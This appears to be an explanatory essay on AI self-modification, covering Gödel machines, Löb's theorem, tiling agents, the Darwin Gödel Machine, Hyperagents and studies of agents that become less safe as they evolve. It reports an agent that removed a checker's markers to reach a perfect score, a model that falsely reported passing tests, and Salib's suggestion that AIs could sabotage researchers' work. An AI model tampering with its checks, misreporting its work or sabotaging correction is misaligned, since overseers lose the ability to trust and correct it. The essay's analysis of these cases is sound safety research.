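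A greater difficulty is that an AI may have good reason to improve itself even if it risks losing its goal. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 5 units of value, measured by its present goal, if it doesn't change. On the same measure, an improved successor would achieve 9 if it kept the goal and 1 if it didn't. If the goal changes with probability d, the expected value of improving is 9(1 − d) + d, or 9 − 8d, which is more than 5 whenever d is below one half. An AI that thought it had a 40% chance of losing its goal should therefore still go ahead. Salib gives good reasons to think that d isn't zero, but his conclusion requires d to be high compared with what the AI stands to gain.

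Salib's remarks in the 2025 interview further weaken the case for staying the same. If a misaligned AI expects its owners to retrain it or switch it off, doing nothing is also dangerous. If this lowers the value of staying the same from 5 to 2, improvement is better as long as d is below 87.5%.

His premises may also fit current systems poorly. In a later article listed by AI Frontiers, he argues that large language models, unlike the AIs in the classic arguments, don't pursue arbitrary and incomprehensible goals. If training tends to give similar systems similar goals, a successor trained in much the same way is less of a threat to its predecessor.

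Salib thinks a pause would be good because it would give people time to solve alignment first. He suggests that AIs might extend the pause, and could save humanity from its own recklessness, by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware to keep them from building better systems. But the researchers might be building the new system to replace one with a faulty goal, in which case an AI that sabotaged their work would be resisting correction.

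## A machine that rewrites its code only when it has a proof

The realistic chess player knew exactly which policy each edit would install and what that policy would do. A real agent seldom knows this much about its modified program, so it needs a test for proposed changes. The strictest test is mathematical proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it.

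### How the machine works

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the world, and it can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a mediocre one. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms on six subjects:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- what instructions and outputs cost, and which inputs count as reward
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs
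- arithmetic, probability theory and other standard mathematics
- the code the machine starts with
- the utility function, for example the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

The environment axioms can range from the weak assumption that some computable probability distribution generates the inputs to a complete description of a predictable world. The axioms can also include the machine's own code without circularity, because a program can print its own text.

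The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that build proofs line by line. A technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record something it has just read from the machine's memory, such as a camera image. It has no way to add any other kind of line, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. It can also propose a replacement program. Before the machine adopts the replacement, the proof has to reach a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

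u(the machine switches at time t₁) > u(the machine does not switch at time t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the machine finishes checking before t₁, it runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. The comparison uses the current utility function, so the machine protects its goal, as a realistic agent does.

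Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem shows that such a machine will not adopt the first small improvement it finds and miss a bigger one. If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of anything the searcher would find later.

Suppose the kitchen robot has 1,000 days left and earns 5 units of utility a day. It finds a rewrite that would earn 6 a day but delete the proof searcher. Switching would yield 6,000 units, compared with 5,000 if the robot never changes. But suppose the present searcher would find, after 100 days, a rewrite that earns 9 a day. Waiting for that rewrite would yield 100 × 5 + 900 × 9 = 8,600 units. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, so a robot with true axioms will never prove it.

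"Globally optimal" therefore means better than waiting for this searcher to find another rewrite. If the searcher would never find the better rewrite, the robot would accept the one that earns 6 a day.

The theorem also assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but they need to be true as well. Gödel showed that if arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". A machine with axioms like that could prove false things about its rewrites without contradicting itself.

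### Why nobody has built a full version

Schmidhuber's search method gives each proof technique a share of the running time proportional to its probability, P, which is higher for shorter techniques. If a technique would find a proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a small multiple of f/P steps. Schmidhuber calls this an optimal order of complexity because 1/P doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. But 1/P can be enormous. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique of twenty instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps, the search may take 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. The machine could rewrite its searcher to make it faster, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof for that rewrite.

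The proofs also require a formal description of the world, and they can be short if that world is simple. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that earns the most reward by continually pressing a lever. Its first program is a very general problem solver that takes a long time to set itself up. With the right axioms, the machine can quickly prove that it should stop setting up and press the lever. A family kitchen is much harder to describe. In principle the machine can use test results, because it can include observations in its proofs and only has to prove that its *expected* utility will rise. But nobody knows how to write that proof for a new speech recogniser in a house with two children.

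Even a machine with unlimited time would have to ignore some good rewrites. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and "this rewrite is useful" could be one of them. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because he thinks that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. That seems too quick. People install software every day without proving anything about it, and they usually benefit. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system with a similar name, relies on tests instead of proofs.)

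### Löb's theorem

An agent that demands proofs has a further problem when its successor demands them too. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a system of axioms that includes arithmetic, and P any statement:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that T already proves, even though this seems like something any sensible reasoner would accept for every statement. If T could prove it for every statement, T would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

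The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and we add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove P, and therefore that adding "P is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. It has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

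In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study what this means for agents that build other agents. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves building agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest case, an agent acts only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal.

Suppose the kitchen robot's goal is that no cup breaks, and it wants to install a successor that follows the same rule. It might reason like this:

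1. My successor will do something only if T proves that it won't break a cup.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So nothing my successor does will break a cup.

The robot reasons in T, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove step 2. It therefore can't approve a successor that is as careful as itself and uses the same axioms, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

The robot could avoid step 2 by predicting each of its successor's actions and checking them itself, but there is little point in building a cleverer successor if the robot can already predict everything it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to trust a successor without knowing which actions it will take. Demski calls this the Vingean Principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

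Many useful edits don't run into the obstacle. To approve the faster route planner, the robot only has to prove that the new planner returns the same routes, which doesn't require showing that T's theorems are true. Changes to the part of the robot that does the proving are harder to justify. Schmidhuber suggests that a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher may be easy to justify. It is probably harder than he suggests, because a faster searcher is useful when it lets the machine act on its proofs sooner, so the machine has to show that acting on its proofs is good.

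### A chain that runs out

One way around the obstacle is to give the parent stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₀ be arithmetic plus some facts about the kitchen. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every statement P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P is true". Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on.

| The agent reasons in | It can approve a successor that reasons in |
|---|---|
| T₃ | T₂, T₁ or T₀ |
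| T₂ | T₁ or T₀ |
| T₁ | T₀ |
| T₀ | none of these |

A robot that starts with T₃₀ and replaces itself every night reaches T₀ after 30 nights. It then can't approve any successor that relies on proofs, not even an exact copy of itself. Its designers could instead start it with a system that includes T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest. That robot can choose a successor that uses any system in the list, but the countdown then starts from that system's number. Logicians can define still stronger systems, but any sequence of successors that moves to a lower system each time eventually ends.

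Another problem is that each version of the robot can prove less than the one before, even though the reason for replacing it was presumably to get something better.

### Parametric polymorphism and the procrastination paradox

A technique called parametric polymorphism keeps the chain from running out. All the agents use the same system, which contains a symbol κ for a natural number whose value they never learn. They accept a weaker principle than "whatever the system proves is true": if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, the statement is true of κ − 1.

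Suppose the robot has to prove that the kitchen won't flood for κ days. It checks that what it does today is safe. Tomorrow's version will act only if it can prove that there will be no flood for κ days starting tomorrow. Today's version may conclude only that there will be none for κ − 1 of those days, but adding today gives the κ days it needs. Tomorrow's version can approve its own successor in the same way.

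*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that an agent of this kind can always build another and continue the chain, because it never discovers anything about κ, including how small κ is.

This approach gives a weaker guarantee. An outside mathematician can show that the result holds for every value of κ, so if the axioms are true, the kitchen will never flood. The robot can't make the same argument without running into Löb's theorem again, so as far as it can prove, κ might be zero, in which case its result doesn't rule out a flood.

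The weaker rule does protect the robot from the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013. Suppose instead that each version of the robot trusts the next completely, in an endless chain, and that the robot's goal is to descale the kettle eventually. Tomorrow's version will act only if it can prove that some version will descale the kettle, so tonight's version concludes that it can safely leave the job. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever descales the kettle, although each had a proof that one would.

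With parametric polymorphism, the robot has to prove that some version of itself will descale the kettle within κ days. Because it can't rule out that κ is zero, it has to descale it today, even if the family wants tea and tomorrow would be more convenient.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves in environments where they can prove certain basic properties of the environment. Causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, are one such environment if they have a particular structure. The agents in the proof are "meliorizers", which look for improvements on a fallback plan rather than insisting on the best possible plan. The Gödel machine works in much the same way, with its current program as the fallback.

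### Trusting one's later probabilities

Another way around Löb's theorem is to give up certainty, since the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. But an agent that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities faces a different puzzle. Let X be the sentence "The agent gives X a probability below one half", and suppose the agent knows exactly what probability it gives X. If that probability were 0.4, X would be true, so the agent should give it a probability of 1. If it were 0.6, X would be false, so the agent should give it 0.

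Paul Christiano and colleagues found a consistent solution, also in 2013. The robot gives X a probability of exactly one half, but it knows its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but never zero, so it can't tell whether X is true. An agent like this can therefore trust itself almost completely. The work proves that such an agent is possible but doesn't provide a design for one, because, as Demski notes, no computer can run the system.

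Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, can run on a computer, though far too slowly for practical use. It assigns probabilities to claims that mathematics settles but the agent has not had time to work out, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. A bookie who has calculated the digit can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who gives this a probability of one half. In Demski's account, the usual Dutch book argument assumes that the bookie knows exactly as much as the agent, and when calculations are unfinished it is unclear what the agent should count as knowing. A logical inductor therefore only has to ensure that no bookie who uses a reasonably fast method and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it.

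Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors have a kind of self-trust. Roughly, supposing that it will later give a claim a probability above 0.9, a logical inductor already gives the claim about 0.9 or more. This is close to van Fraassen's reflection principle, but it applies to an agent whose opinions change through calculation rather than, say, the effects of a drug.

The guarantee holds only in the long run. Early on, a logical inductor's probabilities can be almost anything, and the theorem puts no limit on how long they take to become reliable, so an agent that chose its successor early could choose very badly. An agent could also trust its later beliefs without trusting its later actions. In 2023, Martín Soto and Demski tried to build a version of updateless decision theory on logical induction, but Demski now describes the result as not very good, and the work led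 to no tiling theorem.

### A tiling result from 2025

In March 2025, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketched tiling theorems that set these difficulties aside for now. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to modify it, given the chance. The modifications they consider force a particular response in some later situation. For instance, the robot might solder its own circuits tonight so that it puts the cups on the top rack tomorrow.

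Their first theorem is that an updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. The proof is short. Instead of soldering its circuits, the robot could pretend to solder them and then put the cups on the top rack tomorrow. This looks the same to everyone else, so the payoff is the same.

This agent hardly needs to trust anyone, though, because it chooses all its future responses in one enormous calculation. Dai's first version is more realistic, and its trouble with coordination can give it a reason to modify itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If the agent thinks there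 is an 80% chance that its other self presses red, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although it would have committed itself to green beforehand if it could.

The main theorem therefore assumes that the agent expects no such traps, that each self-modification changes only one response and can't force further modifications, and that the agent knows it will keep following its decision rule. Under these and two more technical assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In keeping with the Vingean Principle, it doesn't have to know which actions it will take later, but it does have to know how good they will be or else overestimate them. Demski and his co-authors consider this a weakness and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

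The theorems also assume that only outward behaviour matters, so they don't account for the time and electricity a program uses. Under that assumption, the robot gains nothing from a faster version of itself, and the theorems therefore don't help an engineer decide which improvements to allow. "Never strictly prefers" also allows ties, like the ones that let the ignorant chess player wreck its own policy.

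### Building a successor and changing oneself

Tiling theorists usually describe self-modification as building a new agent. The logic is the same whether the new program runs on a second robot or overwrites the first, because the parent has to show that decisions it can't foresee will serve its goal. The problem remains even if the program doesn't change, since a robot that leaves its code alone overnight still relies on proofs it will find tomorrow, and it can't show in general that those will be right either.

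In practice, building a successor is different from rewriting oneself. A robot that builds a second robot still exists afterwards, so it can test the new one, watch it work and switch it off. A robot that overwrites itself can do none of this unless someone else keeps a copy of the old program and can restore it. But a separate successor can become a rival, like the second paperclip maker in Salib's argument.

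### Does the problem need its own solution?

Christiano doubts that it does, despite his own work on probabilistic self-trust. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. A is considering whether to bring about an agent B, which may be a new design or just a later version of A. How well things will go if B exists is an uncertain quantity like any other, so if A is good at estimating such quantities, it won't predictably overrate or underrate B. He concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to AI with human-level judgement, and that if they don't, they can safely leave it to that AI.

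Christiano thinks an agent doesn't need an axiom that its own reasoning is sound. People have no such axiom, and they trust themselves as far as experience has shown them to be trustworthy. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgements as it treats those of wise colleagues, as strong evidence, which new considerations can still overturn.

The usual argument for requiring a proof is that an agent may modify itself many times, and a standard of care that is good enough for one change can be much too low for a long series. If each change has a one in a thousand chance of ruining the agent's goal, and the chances are independent, ten changes carry a risk of about 1% and a thousand carry a risk of about 63%. To make a billion changes with a total risk of 1%, the agent would have to keep the risk of each below about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary judgement seems unlikely to provide that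 much confidence, but a formally verified proof might.

An agent could weigh the costs and benefits of each change correctly and still not prevent the disaster. Suppose each change makes the agent 1% more effective but has a 0.1% chance of making it achieve nothing. Each change raises its expected achievement by about 0.9%, so by its own standards it should make every one. After a thousand changes, its expected achievement is more than 7,000 times what it was, but there is a 63% chance that it achieves nothing.

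Christiano disputes the numbers and thinks people should talk about tens of changes, not billions. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system almost fourteen times as efficient, and by then it can redo the earlier design work far better than its predecessors did. An agent can also save up small improvements and install them in packages of 30%, which slows it down by less than a quarter. If each package has a one in a thousand risk, ten of them bring the total risk back to about 1%. He adds that the failures of related changes are highly correlated, so one can't multiply the risks as if they were independent.

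He also thinks that most bugs aren't the kind to worry about. A dangerous bug would have to leave the new program working almost as intended, change its goals, and give it a motive to hide the change. He expects such bugs to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general, particularly if the old version monitors the new one.

Critics are less confident that an agent would notice its mistakes. Suppose a program has two bugs that cancel each other out, and the agent repairs only one. The program then performs worse, and a careful agent will notice and undo the repair. But if the repair also changes what the agent counts as worse, it won't notice the problem. The correlation Christiano mentions can be dangerous because an agent with a blind spot may approve every change that falls within it.

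His argument is convincing for an agent that installs a few large packages of changes while an earlier version or a person can still reverse them, but much less convincing for one that edits itself continually with nobody watching. It also assumes that the agent already shares our values and judges as well as we do, which is the assumption a designer of safeguards would least like to make.

### What a proof requirement lets through

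Suppose engineers put a gate on the kitchen robot that accepts only changes it can prove beneficial. If the axioms are true, no accepted change will lower the robot's expected utility. But the robot's utility function defines what counts as beneficial, so a gate like this would let the cleaning robot delete its routine of stopping for toddlers, with a valid proof. It would also accept an edit removing all checks on the microphone if an axiom stated that the microphone never fails.

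The proof requirement would also block changes that almost anyone would accept. A mathematician who trusts T₀ will readily believe that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so move to T₁. The robot can't justify that step by proof in T₀. Some researchers have worried that this limit would be permanent, with each generation of AI rejecting a sound pattern of reasoning because the previous one did. Christiano expects capable reasoners to adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, as people seem to have done with logic and mathematics. They may well do so if they are free to, but a record of correct predictions would not satisfy the proof requirement.

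For most practical improvements, the only evidence is a record of how they performed. Suppose the old speech recogniser misunderstands 300 of every 10,000 requests, and a new one misunderstood only 2 in a trial of 10,000. Any engineer would install the new one on that evidence. The robot would first have to prove from its axioms that the new one will do better in this kitchen. If it can't, it will keep the old one and go on misunderstanding about 3% of what the family says.

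## Coding agents that edit themselves and keep what scores well

A self-modifying agent can choose changes by testing them, just as engineers install the better speech recogniser because it did well in a trial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so their system makes a change and then measures the result. It consists of coding agents, which are programs that let a large language model read files, edit them and run commands until it has finished a programming task. A coding agent is itself code, so changing itself is another programming task.

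### What the agents can edit

The first agent is deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. The editing tool can only show a whole file or overwrite it. The agent can change anything in its own Python code, including its tools, prompts and workflow (the order in which it calls the model and uses the answers).

The agent can't change its language model, whose weights stay frozen. Zhang and colleagues also didn't let it change the benchmark, the rules for storing and choosing agents, or the step that suggests improvements. This is clearly self-modification by the machinery test, even though the language model, which supplies most of the agent's ability, never changes.

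Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child. The parent itself stays in the archive.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
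5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

A child can therefore stay even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score only affects how often it becomes a parent itself. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, one solves 40% and has one child, and one solves 20% and has none. Their chances of being chosen are about 35%, 48% and 17%. The second agent is more likely to be chosen than the best one because the system has already tried four variations on the best one.

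Keeping weaker agents proved useful. Two ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark scored below their own parents. A gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected both, so their descendants, including the best agent, would never have been created.

### What they gained

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the agent's changes fix them. Polyglot has shorter tasks in six programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

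The agents gave themselves tools for viewing specific lines and replacing specific text. They also learned to try again if a solution was empty or changed only the test files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one. A competent engineer might have added the same features. The result was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent, which solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks.

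To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, each working child replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench score still rose from 20% to 39% when the agent making the edits was never improved, so letting agents edit with their improved code accounts for only the last 11 points. The archive made a bigger difference. Nearly half of the child agents in the full system could no longer do basic code editing. Without an archive, an edit that made the agent worse without breaking it handicapped every later edit.

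The gap between 38% and 28% on Polyglot is only five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the lead is probably real. But choosing the top scorer from dozens of agents tends to pick one that got lucky, and the best agent scored 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. A run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a version without the archive or one with a fixed editor, so some of the lead may come from the extra computation.

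The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. After the same switch, the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8%, only slightly above the first agent's 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues treat both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot result hardly supports this.

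SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The first and last agents used the same model, so memorised answers should have helped both, and memorisation explains the rise in score less well than it explains the final score. Faulty tests do more harm when their results also determine which agents reproduce, because a child that happens to match a wrong test will have more descendants than one that fixes the problem correctly.

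Cheating was also possible because o1 could see the hidden tests when it suggested improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the modified code by hand and found no sign of memorised answers.

### A perfect score without solving the problem

Zhang and colleagues did find cheating in a smaller experiment. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a very long text to work with, it sometimes writes out a tool call and an invented result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. They asked the system to evolve agents that don't do this.

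To detect invented tool results, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in its log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding imitation and one for using real tools every time. The agents couldn't see the checking code.

One agent scored 1.67 through honest attempts, such as deleting fake tool calls from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two edits in its line of descent. It had removed the markers the checker looked for, although its instructions said not to change them, so the model could keep inventing results without the checker detecting them.

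The edit looked like routine tidying, with a comment in the new code about using a "structured format instead of text markers". The benchmark didn't catch it, and a whitelist that allowed changes to logging wouldn't have either. Someone had to read the code to notice what had happened.

This is close to the realistic chess player that keeps its utility function but makes the chess program report a win at every step. The checker stayed frozen, but it relied on a log that the agent's own code produced, and a protected test is reliable only if the agent can't tamper with the evidence the test uses. Hiding the checker still helped, since Zhang and colleagues saw more of this behaviour when they left it visible.

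### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, better coding is supposed to make an agent better at improving itself. This is less plausible for other kinds of work, since getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its code. The fixed step that suggests improvements was also designed for programming.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes that step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with little more than the location of the code, the results of earlier tests and an instruction to change any part of that code.

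They tested the system on programming, on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and on writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly matching the older system without its programming-specific instructions. The other two tasks show the difference more clearly. These are median scores from five runs on tasks the agents hadn't seen:

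| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, with suggestions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The scores of zero for paper decisions exaggerate the progress. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would probably have scored about 0.5. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, but they did not need to be adapted by hand.

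The hyperagents also seem to have learned something general about making improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved meta agents from the paper and robot tasks to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and gave it 50 rounds to improve a task agent. The experienced meta agents raised the score from 0 to 0.63, while the original one typically produced no improvement. But when the hyperagents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, those with experience reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, which isn't a significant difference. Experience helped them improve sooner, and there is little sign that it raised the score they eventually reached.

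The researchers attribute much of the head start to two of the meta agents' inventions. One was a program for tracking scores across generations. The other was a memory in which the agent stored its conclusions, for example that one version judged papers too harshly and that a later, corrected version was too lenient, accepting 94% of them. An agent that has built itself such a memory can change its later behaviour by writing a note, without changing its code.

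Hyperagents still couldn't change the language model's weights, the tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, the selection of parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say keeping the scoring and selection fixed makes the experiments safer and more stable, but they regard it as a limitation to remove in future work. They report promising early experiments with letting the system edit its own rule for choosing parents. They also say their results don't yet show self-improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

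*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July 2026, describes other successors. One is the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This could favour an agent with a mediocre score whose descendants tend to do well. Live-SWE-Agent instead changes its own tools while working on a task.

### What happens to safety

None of these benchmarks measures whether an agent has become more willing to do harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify bad behaviour from one generation to the next. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolated environments with time limits.

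Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested agents that existing self-improvement methods had changed through the model's weights, memory, tools or workflow. The methods were not intended to make the agents unsafe.

One method they examined for updating weights was Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. The resulting models were less safe than the originals on every safety benchmark the researchers plotted, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. An agent for operating a computer also became less safe after training on tasks it had chosen for itself. It no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided fraudulent websites, as it had before the training.

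The memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past work and consults them later. Shao and colleagues let it work through SWE-bench Verified three times, then gave it 160 requests to write malicious software. It refused 87 of them, down from 159 before it had any memories, even though the model's weights had not changed.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a method that searches for better ways to arrange calls to a model. The search began with a single call and ended with three independent attempts followed by a step that chose the best one. That step tended to favour the most detailed answer, so when the request was for malicious software, this seemingly safe workflow could pick a working attack over a harmless imitation.

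Shao and colleagues used the same 160 requests for both memory and workflow, and tried a simple remedy for each. For memory, they told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions. For workflow, they added an instruction to AFlow's final step to pay attention to safety.

| Change | Result | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
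| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Both remedies helped, but neither restored the original level of safety. Extra safety training also fell short when the changes were to a model's weights. It raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original rate.

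The results for tools are harder to interpret as a change in safety, because they don't compare an agent before and after. Shao and colleagues gave agents an innocent task that called for a new tool, then a similar task in which using that tool could be dangerous. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack an archive and later use it on an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight language models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent skipped a check before using a sound tool.

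Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.28% of the time. When the researchers told it to check each project's safety and refuse if it found a problem, it refused 69.0% of the time.

### Are changes to memory and prompts milder?

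A rule that treats only structural changes as self-modification would require review for retraining and new workflows but let an agent add to its memory freely. The experiments don't support the idea that memory changes are less harmful. SE-Agent lost 72 of its 159 refusals after adding to its memory, and AFlow lost 49 of its 58 after adopting a new workflow. Successful attacks rose by 32 out of 160 with memory and by 46 with the workflow.

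We also can't conclude that memory is worse, because the two agents used different models and began at very different levels of safety. AFlow started with only 58 refusals, which limited how far that number could fall. The memory experiment also compared an agent with no notes to one with a set of programming strategies in its prompt, so it doesn't show whether the content of the strategies mattered or whether any long text about programming would have made the agent less likely to refuse.

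A second memory experiment tested what sort of experience leads agents to behave unsafely. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a new request and a record of past actions and how people had rated them, which the agent had to use. In one medical case, reassurance had earned good ratings, so an agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the records, but with them the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average. Telling the models not to treat memories as rules reduced this to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, the figures show how strongly memory can influence an agent, not how often this would happen in normal use.

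They also let a customer service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it gave someone an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds were a good way to get high ratings. A safety test every ten training steps would have caught the gradual decline in the Absolute-Zero models early, but when an agent builds its own memory, a single bad experience just after a test could cause most of the decline in safety before the next one.

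The refund case is also a problem for the rule that an agent should accept only the beliefs that its current standards prescribe given its evidence. Refunds may well lead to high ratings, and the agent had evidence that they do. The agent lacked a reason to care about anything besides the rating. The policy test wouldn't catch the change either if memory counts as part of the agent's history.

Prompts can have effects just as large. A short instruction raised the refusal rate for malicious projects by almost 62 percentage points. An agent that can edit its own prompts could delete such an instruction, perhaps just to shorten the prompt. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, prompts are part of the code that agents rewrite, and its benchmarks would not penalise the deletion.

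Shao and colleagues recommend testing every modified component for safety before it goes into use, keeping versions that engineers can restore, and having people review any change to the agent's goals or safety rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest making safety part of the score that guides evolution. That would give safer agents more descendants, but it would also reward agents for fooling the safety test, as the agent that removed the markers did. A separate test that affects only whether an agent goes into use has less of this problem, at least if the agents never learn the result. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that even an agent that keeps behaving well in tests, without fooling them, can change in ways that make it harder to correct later.

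### Models that help build the next model

The companies that develop language models now use them to develop new ones. Anthropic's model Claude now writes most of the company's code, 80% according to The Next Web (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) and over 90% according to The Decoder (*Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*).

Much of the work is ordinary engineering. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* mentions writing code and setting up infrastructure. When Claude writes code for training a new model, it helps to build a successor with separate weights, and its own weights don't change.

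Live-SWE-Agent contrasts most clearly with the release of a new language model. It makes a tool in the middle of a task and then uses it, with no time for a full benchmark run in between. A new language model takes far longer to produce, and the old one remains available for comparison while people test the new one and decide whether to release it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is between the two. Each parent agent stays in the archive after it writes a child, but no person has to approve the child before it writes children of its own.

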